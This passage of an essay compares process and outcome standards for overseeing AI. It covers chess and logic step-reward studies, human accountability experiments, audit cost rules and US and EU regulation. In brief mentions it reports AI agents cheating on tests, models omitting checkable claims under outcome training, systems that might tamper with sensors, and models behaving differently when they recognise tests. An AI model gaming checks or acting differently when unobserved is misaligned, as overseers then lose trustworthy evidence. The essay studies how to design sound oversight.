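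The theorem also assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, but one invalid step ruins a proof. Ren and Xie studied tasks in which an attempt scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and only one combination succeeds. Almost every attempt scores 0, and a 0 doesn't show which steps were wrong. By their formula, a learner could need more than 262,000 attempts to get within one eighth of the best possible success rate, and each further step would double that number. Step labels would show which choices to change.

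Gathering new data doesn't always help. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can often learn efficiently from outcomes if it chooses its own attempts. But the paper also constructs a two-step task where learning from outcome labels takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step labels as the reward function becomes more complex.

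These theorems are about how well a learner can earn the reward, whatever the reward is for, and not about valid reasoning. If the reward is for right answers, the pen calculation with two cancelling mistakes earns the full reward. An overseer could instead give each step a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The total reward would then be the number of valid steps, and someone would have to check every step to calculate it.

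The same limit applies to step rewards that developers calculate from outcomes. The advantage of a step is the difference it makes to the expected reward:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A step's advantage is Q − V, where V is the expected reward before the step and Q is the expected reward after it. If a model reaches the right answer 50 percent of the time before writing a step and 90 percent of the time after, the step has an advantage of 0.4. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding advantages leads to the same best policy as rewarding outcomes. Advantages are therefore a good way to credit individual steps for success, but an invalid step that helps the model reach the right answer still earns a positive reward.

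### Rewarding claims that a program can check

A developer can avoid both human labels and learned graders if a program can check what the model writes. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call this verifiable process supervision. They tested it on chess, where the rules settle some claims and Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can assess others. The method has three stages:

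1. Fine-tune a language model on 10,000 example traces with a fixed layout. Each trace analyses up to three moves. For each move, it states facts such as whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how likely the player is to win, and how play might continue.
2. Have the model solve chess puzzles. A program extracts the claims from each trace and compares them with the rules and with Stockfish's analysis.
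3. Reward the model for its move and for the accuracy of its claims.

The reward is

R = R_format + R_accuracy + λ × Σ wₖrₖ

R_format rewards the right layout. R_accuracy is another network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. Each rₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for one of seven kinds of claim or check, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The researchers set λ to 1, so a trace with perfect claims earns as much for its reasoning as it would for a move rated a certain win.

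A claimed chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, no credit if it is 10 or more points away, and partial credit that falls linearly in between. If Stockfish's figure is 82 percent and the model writes 87 percent, rₖ is 1 − (5 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.5.

The weight for each kind of claim changes during training so that the model gets more credit for correct claims of the kinds it still does badly on. The model soon learned to recognise checks, so the weight for that claim fell from one seventh to the minimum of 0.05. The weight for predicting how play would continue rose to 0.24.

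For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the same fine-tuned model without rewarding its claims. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on puzzles it had not seen:

| Measure | Fine-tuning only | Outcome reward | Outcome and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best move | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| Chose the move its own trace rated highest (consistency) | 0.961 | 0.721 | 0.978 |
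| Average error in the chance of winning, in percentage points | 31.0 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| Described captures correctly | 0.399 | 0.215 | 0.615 |
| Average number of different moves analysed | 2.19 | 1.65 | 3.10 |

Rewarding the claims didn't make the model worse at choosing moves. It also kept the traces consistent, whereas the outcome reward made them less consistent. But the fine-tuned model was already 96.1 percent consistent, so the step reward mostly preserved what the model had learned from the example traces. A consistent trace can also be inaccurate, since a model can misjudge every move and still choose the one it rated highest. Even with both rewards, the model's estimates of the chance of winning were off by 22 points on average.

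Some of the damage from the outcome reward came from missing claims rather than false ones. The researchers counted a missing estimate as an error of 100 points. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the average error after outcome training was 100 points and consistency was 0, which suggests that the model had practically stopped giving estimates. Estimates earned no reward, so training did not encourage the model to keep writing them. A trace that omits its reasons and one that contradicts itself are both bad for an auditor, but they are different problems.

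The claims also seemed to have more influence on the final move. When the researchers changed which move the trace rated highest, the model trained with both rewards changed its answer in 94 percent of positions, compared with 42 percent for the model trained on outcomes. This is evidence that step rewards can make a trace more faithful as well as more accurate, at least when the trace has a fixed layout.

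The results on school mathematics were similar. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got about 76 percent of answers right whether it was trained with the outcome reward alone or with both rewards. With the outcome reward alone, 66 percent of its written calculations were correct, and its answer matched its working 62 percent of the time. With both rewards, these figures were 91 and 89 percent.

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the programmed chess checks with a language model that graded each trace for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The resulting traces often rambled like someone thinking aloud, and two other language models rated them below those produced under the programmed checks. Rewarding a trace for how it looks can make it worse evidence of how well the model reasons.

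Checking the claims added only about 3 percent to the training time, because Stockfish had analysed the positions beforehand. The harder requirement is having a checker like Stockfish. A developer training a model on medical cases could check a dose calculation this way, but not a claim about which of two diseases better explains a cough.

### Checking steps with a logic program

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) applied step rewards to logic puzzles written in English. They first asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write complete Lean proofs alongside its explanations, but few of the proofs worked. They then gave it the easier task of writing each step in English and adding a short record that contains a label, the earlier statements the step uses, its conclusion in formal notation,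 and the logical rule.

If the premises are that Hattie volunteers and that anyone who volunteers gains respect, the record would list both premises and the conclusion that Hattie gains respect. A logic program then checks whether the conclusion follows, without needing a formal proof from the model or having to solve the whole puzzle. Each step may use at most four earlier statements, which prevents the model from packing a long argument into one step.

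The reward depends on both the answer and the steps:

- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct
- 0 otherwise

The researchers compared this with a reward for format and answers alone. The table gives results on hard puzzles, as percentages of all puzzles.

| Training | Right answer | Right answer and valid reasoning |
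|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 46.0 | 9.0 |
| Outcome reward | 91.3 | 22.0 |
| Step reward with complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 |
| Step reward with short records | 93.0 | 76.1 |

With the outcome reward, only about 24 percent of right answers had valid reasoning. The step reward with short records raised this to about 82 percent without reducing accuracy. The puzzles had true-or-false answers, so bad arguments could often reach the right one. Unlike in chess, outcome training didn't make the reasoning worse, since about 20 percent of the starting model's right answers had valid reasoning.

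The gain carried over to harder puzzles that the researchers wrote separately, where the share of puzzles answered correctly with valid reasoning rose from 12 to 56 percent. It also carried over to a second type of puzzle, about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

These figures are less certain than the chess results because a language model, gpt-oss-120B, judged whether the reasoning was valid, and such judges make mistakes. The method changed the format as well as the reward, so the stricter format for writing steps may account for some of the improvement. A trace can also pass the logic program despite a flaw in its English explanation, because the program checks only the formal records.

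### The case for supervising process

Chess puzzles and logic puzzles have known answers, so developers can reward outcomes there if they want to. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun were more concerned with tasks where nobody will know the outcome in time. Their argument, in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), a post for the research organisation Ought, runs roughly as follows:

1. Many of the most important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy, rarely give useful feedback on results.
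2. Where feedback does exist, it measures whether things seem good rather than whether they are good. A capable enough system may find it easier to improve the measurement, for example by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.
3. People can judge work without seeing its results if they can divide it into short tasks that make sense individually.
4. So developers should build systems from such tasks and supervise how the system does each one.

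Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted trust in AI systems to rest on the same kind of understanding. A system that reviews research on iron supplements might clarify the question, search for studies, check each one for bias, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A person could demonstrate or correct any of these steps without knowing whether the supplements would help a particular patient.

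The first premise is strong, since no reward can depend on an outcome that occurs after the model is out of use. The second is easier to accept now that AI agents sometimes cheat on tests. The third is more doubtful, because a forecast can depend on how its many considerations fit together, and people may approve every part of an analysis that omits the most important consideration.

The argument also supports rewarding valid steps less than it may seem to. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted systems built from parts whose roles people understand, with as little hidden computation as possible. Rewarding the reasoning trace of one large network doesn't achieve this, because the network can still do much of its computation outside the trace. They also recognised that training a whole system on results nearly always improves at least one measure of performance, which gives developers a reason to abandon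 separate parts. They thought vision and language research had already moved in that direction.

### Methods that people would not approve

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks supervising process could make systems much less capable. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), he considers Holden Karnofsky's version, in which people rate each action an AI proposes and the results don't affect the reward. Byrnes agrees that this solves one problem, because training would never reward a system for gaining money or influence through its actions in the world, but he doubts the system would get much done.

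His best-known example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The move was strong, but experts couldn't see why AlphaGo chose it. A system rewarded only for moves that experts approved would probably have learned to avoid it. Similarly, a simple rule may predict well even though nobody can give a convincing argument for any single prediction. Rewarding convincing arguments would push a model away from that rule.

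Byrnes also thinks that supervisors would lack context. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its bolts. To reward that proposal properly, a supervisor would have to know why that question was more useful than thousands of similar ones, which could mean redoing much of the design work. He expects explanations written for such supervisors to gradually become manipulative.

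The strength of this objection depends on who or what approves the steps. Lean accepts any step that follows from the axioms, however unfamiliar, so rewarding steps that pass a check like this excludes invalid methods but not unfamiliar ones. The chess reward is less neutral, because it would penalise a model that understood a position better than Stockfish. The objection is strongest when people approve the steps, because rewarding their approval also teaches a model to avoid whatever they don't yet understand.

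In those subjects, a developer could reward results in training and use step checks only to choose among finished answers. The model would be free to find its own methods, and the overseer could still require a valid argument. But training on results may leave the overseer with little to check, as it did when the smaller chess model stopped estimating its chances. The developer could prevent this by also rewarding the model for stating its main claims in a checkable form, and by reserving some checks for audits so that the model never trains on them.

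## What being judged on process or results does to people

Organisations had to choose between rewarding good procedure and rewarding results long before language models existed. US intelligence agencies faced this choice after they failed to predict the attacks of September 11, 2001, and misjudged whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency can judge its analysts on how they reach their conclusions (process accountability), on whether those conclusions prove right (outcome accountability), or on both.

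*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reports that the official 2007 US standards for analysts mostly emphasised process. They required analysts to describe how reliable their sources were, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. The last standard required accurate judgements, but included the caveat that accuracy can be hard to establish.

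Defenders of process accountability think it unfair to punish analysts for events that nobody could have foreseen, and they expect analysts who fear punishment to stick to the consensus. Accuracy is also hard to score when a government acts on a warning and prevents an attack. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that procedures can become rituals, with analysts trying to look rigorous instead of trying to understand the world. Scoring accuracy also protects a dissenter who keeps being right even though her colleagues call her careless.

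People can game either system. When managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Tetlock and Mellers point out that analysts could raise their accuracy scores by taking on more easy questions.

### A ten-month forecasting experiment

The largest test of these arguments took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports on 1,850 people who forecast world events between August 2014 and June 2015. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update their forecasts until each question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

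Everyone first took 90 minutes of training in practices such as looking up how often similar events had happened before, revising forecasts as news came in, and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. They told the outcome group that only accuracy mattered, and the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process mattered, so bad luck could not hurt their scores. In the mixed group, accuracy and process counted equally.

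The process score ran from 0 to 100 and had two halves:

- **Behaviour.** The researchers counted how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their written justifications, how many news stories they opened and how many substantial comments they wrote. They chose these measures because they had gone with accuracy in the previous three years. Team members had a few extra measures.
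- **Ratings.** Other trained forecasters, who were not competing with the writers, rated the justifications from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well they applied the training. They saw neither the writer's name nor the forecast itself. About eleven people rated each justification.

To compare the groups, the researchers averaged each group's forecasts every day and calculated Brier scores for the averages. Their scores run from 0 to 2, so on yes/no questions they are twice those used for the rain forecasts earlier. The third column below gives a constant forecast that would produce each score on yes/no questions.

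| Group | Brier score of pooled forecasts | Same score as always giving the actual outcome | Readings of a justification that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Mixed | 0.30 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% | 10.6% |

The outcome group was more accurate than the process group by a modest but statistically significant margin. Among individual forecasters, the gap was smaller and was significant on only one of two accuracy measures.

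The outcome group's lead also grew over time. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group moved ahead on later ones. The researchers had expected the process group to lead at first, because the guidelines would protect people from common errors, and to fall behind later. Individuals in the mixed group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout. In the pooled forecasts, the outcome group's lead also grew while each question was open.

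The researchers suggest that the outcome group was freer to experiment and could use results to learn things the guidelines had missed. But the outcome and mixed groups also got accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but got no detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. People may therefore have improved because they could see their scores, rather than because they were judged on them.

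The researchers also acknowledge that they could test only one version of each regime. Better guidelines or faster feedback might have helped the process group. They defend their guidelines by noting that the training had improved accuracy in earlier years, and that people in all three groups who reported using it more were more accurate. However, an outcome group that received no training that season scored 0.27, about the same as the trained outcome group. The process group may have been following advice that made little difference that year, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this version of process accountability than against process accountability in general.

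A further comparison suggests that some accountability is better than none. On a separate platform, forecasters who got no feedback scored 0.41, while a group judged on outcomes scored 0.28 (lower is better). But the researchers say the two groups were not well matched, and the no-feedback group had no training.

The process group's justifications helped readers more than the outcome group's did. Out of 1,000 readings, 106 led the reader to change a forecast, compared with 82 for the outcome group. In all groups, about 85 percent of these changes made the forecast more accurate, so the process group's justifications improved roughly 90 forecasts and the outcome group's roughly 70.

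The process group's justifications were more persuasive, but the average improvement per changed forecast was about the same whichever group had written the justification. The researchers partly rewarded this persuasiveness, since half of the process score depended on whether other forecasters found the justifications useful. Still, the process group's justifications improved the most forecasts by others, even though its own pooled forecasts were the least accurate. An organisation that scored only its members' accuracy would have missed that contribution.

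### When having to explain a judgement helps

Earlier laboratory studies had mostly favoured process accountability. In one of the best known, published in 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people for probability judgements. Process accountability improved calibration, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happened closer to 70 percent of the time. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that calibration improved only in the first experiment. In the second, people became better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Overall accuracy did not improve in either experiment.

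The comparison with outcome accountability may also have been unfair. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, Sluga notes that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates promised the outcome group cash prizes for the five most accurate people. Such a prize can reward gambling, because someone who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance may be more likely to finish in the top five by reporting 100 percent than by reporting 70.

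de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, asked which kinds of task benefit. In the task that Sluga later repeated, people played a marketing manager who had to predict how popular various phones would be from their colour, size, shape and keyboard. They learned from feedback after each prediction. The process group expected to explain how they could work out a phone's popularity, while the outcome group expected to be judged on accuracy alone.

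In the simpler tasks, the effects of the features added up. A red case might add 3 points to a phone's popularity and a large size 2 points, whatever its other features. In the more complex tasks, the features interacted, so red might add 3 points to a large phone but take 3 away from a small one. Across three studies, process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability when effects added up, but not when they interacted.

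de Langhe and colleagues explain this by two ways of making such judgements:

1. People can work out how much each feature matters and add up the effects. This takes deliberate analysis, and expecting to explain it makes people do it more carefully. It works when effects really do add up.
2. People can remember similar phones and guess that a new one will be about as popular. This works even when features interact, because a memory of a small red phone already contains the combination. But recall is largely automatic, so expecting to explain it doesn't improve it.

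In the example with interacting features, red has no effect on average if half the phones are large. Someone who carefully estimated the effect of colour alone would conclude that colour didn't matter, and would be wrong about every phone.

This explanation is plausible, but later experiments cast doubt on the size of the effect. When Sluga repeated the additive phone task, the process group again predicted more accurately, but the difference was about half as large and could have been due to chance. He also cites another team that found no significant effect. In his experiments on choosing between two options, the outcome group did slightly better, whether take-the-best worked well or badly.

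Hoffmann and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They asked people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length and spots. The effects of the features on toxicity interacted in one experiment, with 144 people, and added up in the other, with 110. Some participants had to justify their judgements on 20 of the 250 practice trials, without knowing in advance which ones. Having to justify their judgements changed neither their accuracy nor how they reached those judgements, though they were slightly less confident just after giving a justification.

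The comparison group here did not have to justify anything, so Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found a difference because outcome accountability worsens judgment, not because process accountability improves it. But everyone in their experiments earned money for accuracy, so the justification group was judged on both process and results. It is also unclear why outcome accountability would worsen judgment in the laboratory when the outcome group did best in the forecasting tournament. One possible reason is that the forecasters had ten months to learn from their results, while most laboratory participants had a single session.

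### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People who judge decisions are biased by the results, a tendency called outcome bias. For the five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. The students knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, so the results gave them no further evidence of how good the decisions were. They still rated decisions more favourably when the results were good. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first study with 692 people instead of the original 20 and found the same bias.

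Suppose one treatment cures 90 percent of patients and another cures 80 percent. A doctor gives a patient the better treatment and it fails. She still made the right choice, and anyone who knows the cure rates should say so. An overseer who doesn't know which treatment is better can learn only a little from the result. If half of all doctors choose the better treatment, a failure lowers the chance that this doctor did from 50 to 33 percent (10 in 30), and a cure raises it only to 53 percent (90 in 170).

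A single result is therefore weak evidence of how good a decision was, but outcome bias leads people to treat it as strong. Auditing the outcomes of many cases reduces this problem. The better treatment would cure about 900 of 1,000 patients and the other about 800, a difference far too large to be explained by luck.

Outcome bias can also distort a step audit. An auditor who knows that a diagnosis was wrong may find fault with reasonable steps, and one who knows it was right may overlook a bad step. Auditors should therefore read the reasoning before they learn the result, as the raters in the forecasting tournament did. Picking cases for review at random also helps, because an organisation that investigates only its failures will miss bad decisions that happened to turn out well.

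### What carries over to AI systems

Some explanations of the human results depend on feelings and social position. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review the idea that outcome accountability makes people so anxious that they think rigidly, while process accountability reassures them that following a defensible procedure will keep them safe. They also suspect that experimenters often showed the process group more respect by promising to interview them about their thinking, while offering the outcome group only a bonus. The evidence for anxiety is thin even in people. Sluga knows of only one study that measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

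Neither explanation gives an overseer reason to expect the same effects in a model. People change their behaviour because they expect to be judged, whereas training changes the model itself. Instructions can also affect what a model does, as when Vaid's agents cheated after being told that their work only had to pass the visible tests. But experiments on people couldn't have established that about AI agents.

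Another difference is that developers can't rely on a vague standard with models the way experimenters can with people. Patil and colleagues note that most laboratory studies deliberately kept people from knowing what the evaluator considered good reasoning. Because people couldn't aim at a known standard, they thought more broadly and looked for weaknesses in their own arguments. Real organisations usually have written rules, and people may just follow them, even the bad ones. A model, however, learns what the scorer rewards from training on thousands of scored attempts, whether or not anyone has written it down.

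The distinction between additive and interacting tasks may also matter when testing AI systems. The explanation de Langhe and colleagues give is about human memory, and a neural network needn't have the same two ways of judging. But requiring reasons could still favour whatever is easy to put into words. A hospital that requires its AI system to justify each diagnosis should check whether accuracy falls for patients whose symptoms matter mainly in combination, as well as overall.

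The finding most likely to carry over to AI systems is that explicit reasoning is useful to other people. A doctor who reads why a system suspects a blood clot can add a fact the system didn't have, such as a recent long flight. A probability alone would help her much less. The explanation can be useful in this way even if it doesn't accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion.

However, persuasive explanations helped in the tournament because most of them moved readers closer to the truth. The writers had little to gain by misleading anyone. A model that developers reward for convincing people could change more minds without being right more often, and its explanations would then do harm. An overseer can test for this as the tournament's researchers did, by recording people's answers before and after they read the model's reasoning and scoring both against the truth.

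## Choosing a standard for a particular use

A hospital, a bank and a mathematician could all use the same AI model and have good reasons to hold it to different standards. An overseer can choose a standard by answering five questions about the intended use, in this order:

1. Can someone check each answer cheaply before relying on it? If so, they should check every answer, as with two numbers that are supposed to multiply to 8,051. It then matters little how the system reasons or how often it is right.
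2. Could the system give an argument for its answer? If it can't, as when AlphaFold 3 predicts a protein structure, the overseer has to rely on success rates and on any error estimates the system provides.
3. How much harm would one wrong answer do? If the harm is large compared with the cost of an audit, it may be worth checking the steps behind every answer.
4. How far may the cases in use differ from those in the test? The more they differ, the less a success rate is worth and the stronger the case for checking steps.
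5. Do the people affected have a claim to reasons? If so, a high success rate isn't enough, because someone has to be able to say why the decision went against them.

The first questions are whether the system's outputs are easy to check and whether an argument for them is possible, because the answers can settle the choice before anyone has to estimate consequences. The last question is whether anyone is entitled to reasons, since such a right can override every other consideration. If a bank must give reasons for refusing a loan, it can't use a system that provides none, however accurate the system is.

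A model may behave differently in use than in a test, even on exactly the same kind of cases, simply because nobody is testing it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Running the test inside the normal workflow, on real cases not marked as tests, should reduce this problem.

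### When a step audit is worth its cost

A step audit of every answer pays for itself if

(1 − r) × d × L > c + r × f × k

where

- r is the system's reliability, the share of its answers that are right
- d is the share of wrong answers that the audit catches
- L is the loss from relying on a wrong answer
- c is the cost of auditing one answer
- f is the share of right answers that the audit rejects
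- k is the cost of rejecting a right answer, such as the time a doctor spends redoing the case.

The left side is the average loss that the audit prevents per answer, and the right side is its average cost. Suppose a system is right 98 percent of the time, and an audit costs £40 per answer, catches 70 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. Each right answer rejected costs £100. The average cost is then 40 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 100 = £49.80. If an error costs £10,000, the audit prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × 10,000 = £140, so it is worthwhile. If an error costs £1,000, it prevents only £14 and isn't worthwhile. The audit breaks even when an error costs about £3,560.

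A more reliable system is less worth auditing. If the system were right 99.8 percent of the time, an error would have to cost about £35,700 before the audit paid for itself.

The rule assumes that r is known, but an overseer can only estimate it. If the 98 percent comes from 392 right answers in a test of 400, the true rate could plausibly be from 96 to 99 percent. The break-even loss could then be from about £1,800 to £7,100, so the test doesn't settle whether to audit when an error costs £5,000.

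The share of wrong answers caught, d, is even harder to estimate. Most tests of checkers measure something different, the share of bad steps caught. A model that works correctly from an old price list makes no bad steps, so an auditor who checks only the steps will miss every wrong answer that results. The best way to estimate d is to give auditors some answers already known to be wrong, without telling them which.

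Averages also leave out things that matter. One loss of £10 million counts the same as a thousand losses of £10,000, although a small company might survive the thousand losses spread over many years and go bankrupt after the single one. The hospital pays for the audit while the patient suffers most of the harm from an error, so a hospital that counts only its own costs will audit too little. The rule also ignores that an audit may reveal why a system went wrong and so prevent the same error in thousands of later cases.

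The rule also compares an audit only with doing nothing, but the same money might instead buy better answers. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports, with a fixed token budget for each. One version of the system looked up relevant passages and answered once. The other planned its search, then ran its answer through a checker that tested the citations, arithmetic and units. With larger budgets, it could try again after a failed check.

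| Token budget | Right answers, single attempt | Right answers, planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000 tokens, planning left the second version no room for an answer. Its advantage at larger budgets probably came more from planning than from checking. At 1,500 tokens it could write only one answer, so a failed check couldn't lead to a better one, yet it was already 3.4 points ahead. Its lead stayed between 3 and 5 points when larger budgets allowed further attempts.

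### Four uses

The table applies the five questions to four uses.

| | Mathematical proof | Geopolitical forecast | Medical triage | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check before use? | Yes, if the proof is formal | No | No | For some claims |
| Argument possible? | Yes | Only a partial one | Only a partial one | For claims, less so for emphasis |
| Harm from one error | Spreads to later results | Depends on the decision | Possibly a death | Depends on the decision |
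| Difference from tests | Large for new problems | Large in a crisis | Large in an epidemic | Large, as each report is new |
| Claim to reasons? | Yes, for those who will build on the proof | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Main standard | Validity | Reliability | Reliability, with some step audits | Both |

Suppose a mathematician wants an AI system to prove a lemma, a minor result that supports a larger one. If the system writes the proof in Lean, a proof assistant can check it with some computing time, and will reject a correct formal proof only if the machine runs out of time or memory. A good track record is much weaker evidence, because the new lemma may be harder than anything the system has proved before. The mathematician should check the formal statement herself, since the proof assistant can't check whether it is the one she needs. If she has only a prose proof, she can ask for a formal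 version before paying an expert to read the prose one. Track records can still help her decide which of several proofs to check first.

For a geopolitical forecast, the best evidence is the system's scores on similar questions that have already closed, although scores from a calm year may be a poor guide to its accuracy in a crisis. The cost rule doesn't apply directly, because a forecast of 22 percent is neither right nor wrong. An audit is useful only if it could change a decision.

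Suppose an aid agency can move supplies to a border for £20,000, which would save it £100,000 if fighting broke out. It should move them if the chance of fighting is above 20 percent. If the system's forecast is 70 percent, an audit that could change it by only ten points is a waste of money. But if the forecast is 22 percent, an auditor might find that the system relied on an outdated report and lower the forecast to 12 percent. The agency would then save £20,000 by not moving the supplies and give up an expected benefit of £12,000, so the audit would be worth £8,000. For a forecast about 2050, the agency would have to rely on the argument and on consistency checks, and could be much less confident in the forecast.

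**Medical triage.** A hospital can measure reliability, because it usually learns within days how ill a patient was. It has to follow up patients it sent home, since those who get worse may go to another hospital. It should also measure each kind of decision separately. Suppose the system sorts patients into "urgent" and "can wait", and that a doctor's audit costs £15, catches 60 percent of wrong decisions and rejects 5 percent of right ones. The other figures, also invented, differ between the two decisions:

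| | "Can wait" | "Urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 0.5% | 30% |
| Loss from a wrong decision | £50,000 (a missed emergency) | £150 (needless tests) |
| Cost of rejecting a right decision | £200 (a needless urgent examination) | £2,000 (delayed treatment) |
| Average loss prevented by an audit | £150 | £27 |
| Average cost of an audit | £25 | £85 |

The hospital should therefore audit the decisions that are right 99.5 percent of the time, not those that are right only 70 percent of the time. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would not have shown which decisions to audit.

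**An open-ended research report.** A research report has no answer key, so people have to judge the whole work. The research group Epoch AI does this with tasks from its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used the standards they expect of human work to judge models on tasks such as planning a research project. The leading models averaged 65 percent in October 2026.

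Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent.

A model can average 82 percent with no task up to standard, just as a ten-step trace can be 90 percent valid and still fail, because the missing part may be the one that matters. The two models also roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so success on easily graded tasks was a poor guide to success on these.

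A step audit would have missed many of the faults Hong found. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Every claim in a report can be supported even if the most important one is hard to find. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a strong reason not to let a model be the only judge of a report it wrote.

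The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, compares an AI agent's work with a paid professional's work on the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports that human judges found the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's in 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test began. With agents improving this quickly, an overseer can't rely on last year's grades, but repeating the comparison means paying for more human judging.

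An overseer can apply both standards to a single report. Suppose a city council asks an AI system whether to buy electric buses. Before reading the report, a transport expert should list what it has to cover, such as how far the buses can go in cold weather, so that omissions are easy to notice. Staff can then check the sources and calculations behind the few claims the recommendation depends on. The council should also sometimes pay someone to answer the same question independently and compare the two answers.

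### What US bank supervisors and EU law require

The three US agencies that supervise banks issued new guidance on April 17, 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers quantitative models, such as one that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. It recommends both reasons and results:

- Conceptual soundness means examining the model's design, assumptions and data. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models.
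- Outcomes analysis means comparing the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- Ongoing monitoring means checking whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

The guidance is close to computational reliabilism because it concerns reasons to trust the model rather than reasons for each output. Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model should still understand its design and analyse outcomes, even if it never sees the code.

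The guidance isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover language models that write reasoning traces. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, announced a plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems. The gap matters because banks may soon use these systems for important decisions. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes an OCC report that raised this possibility and warned that advanced AI is hard to explain and validate.

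The EU AI Act's right to an explanation, by contrast, requires reasons and not results. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers people subject to a decision that an organisation based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Showing that the system is right 99 percent of the time would not satisfy this right. (Article 15 of the Act does require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but that is a duty on the companies that provide them.)

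It is unclear how much use people can make of Article 86 yet. Under *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from August 2, 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that regulators can enforce an EU law once it is "applicable". But an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. On a plain reading, the right already exists, but the rules that determine which systems it covers don't yet apply.

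*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. If the law allows a fully automated decision with serious effects, the person affected can contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

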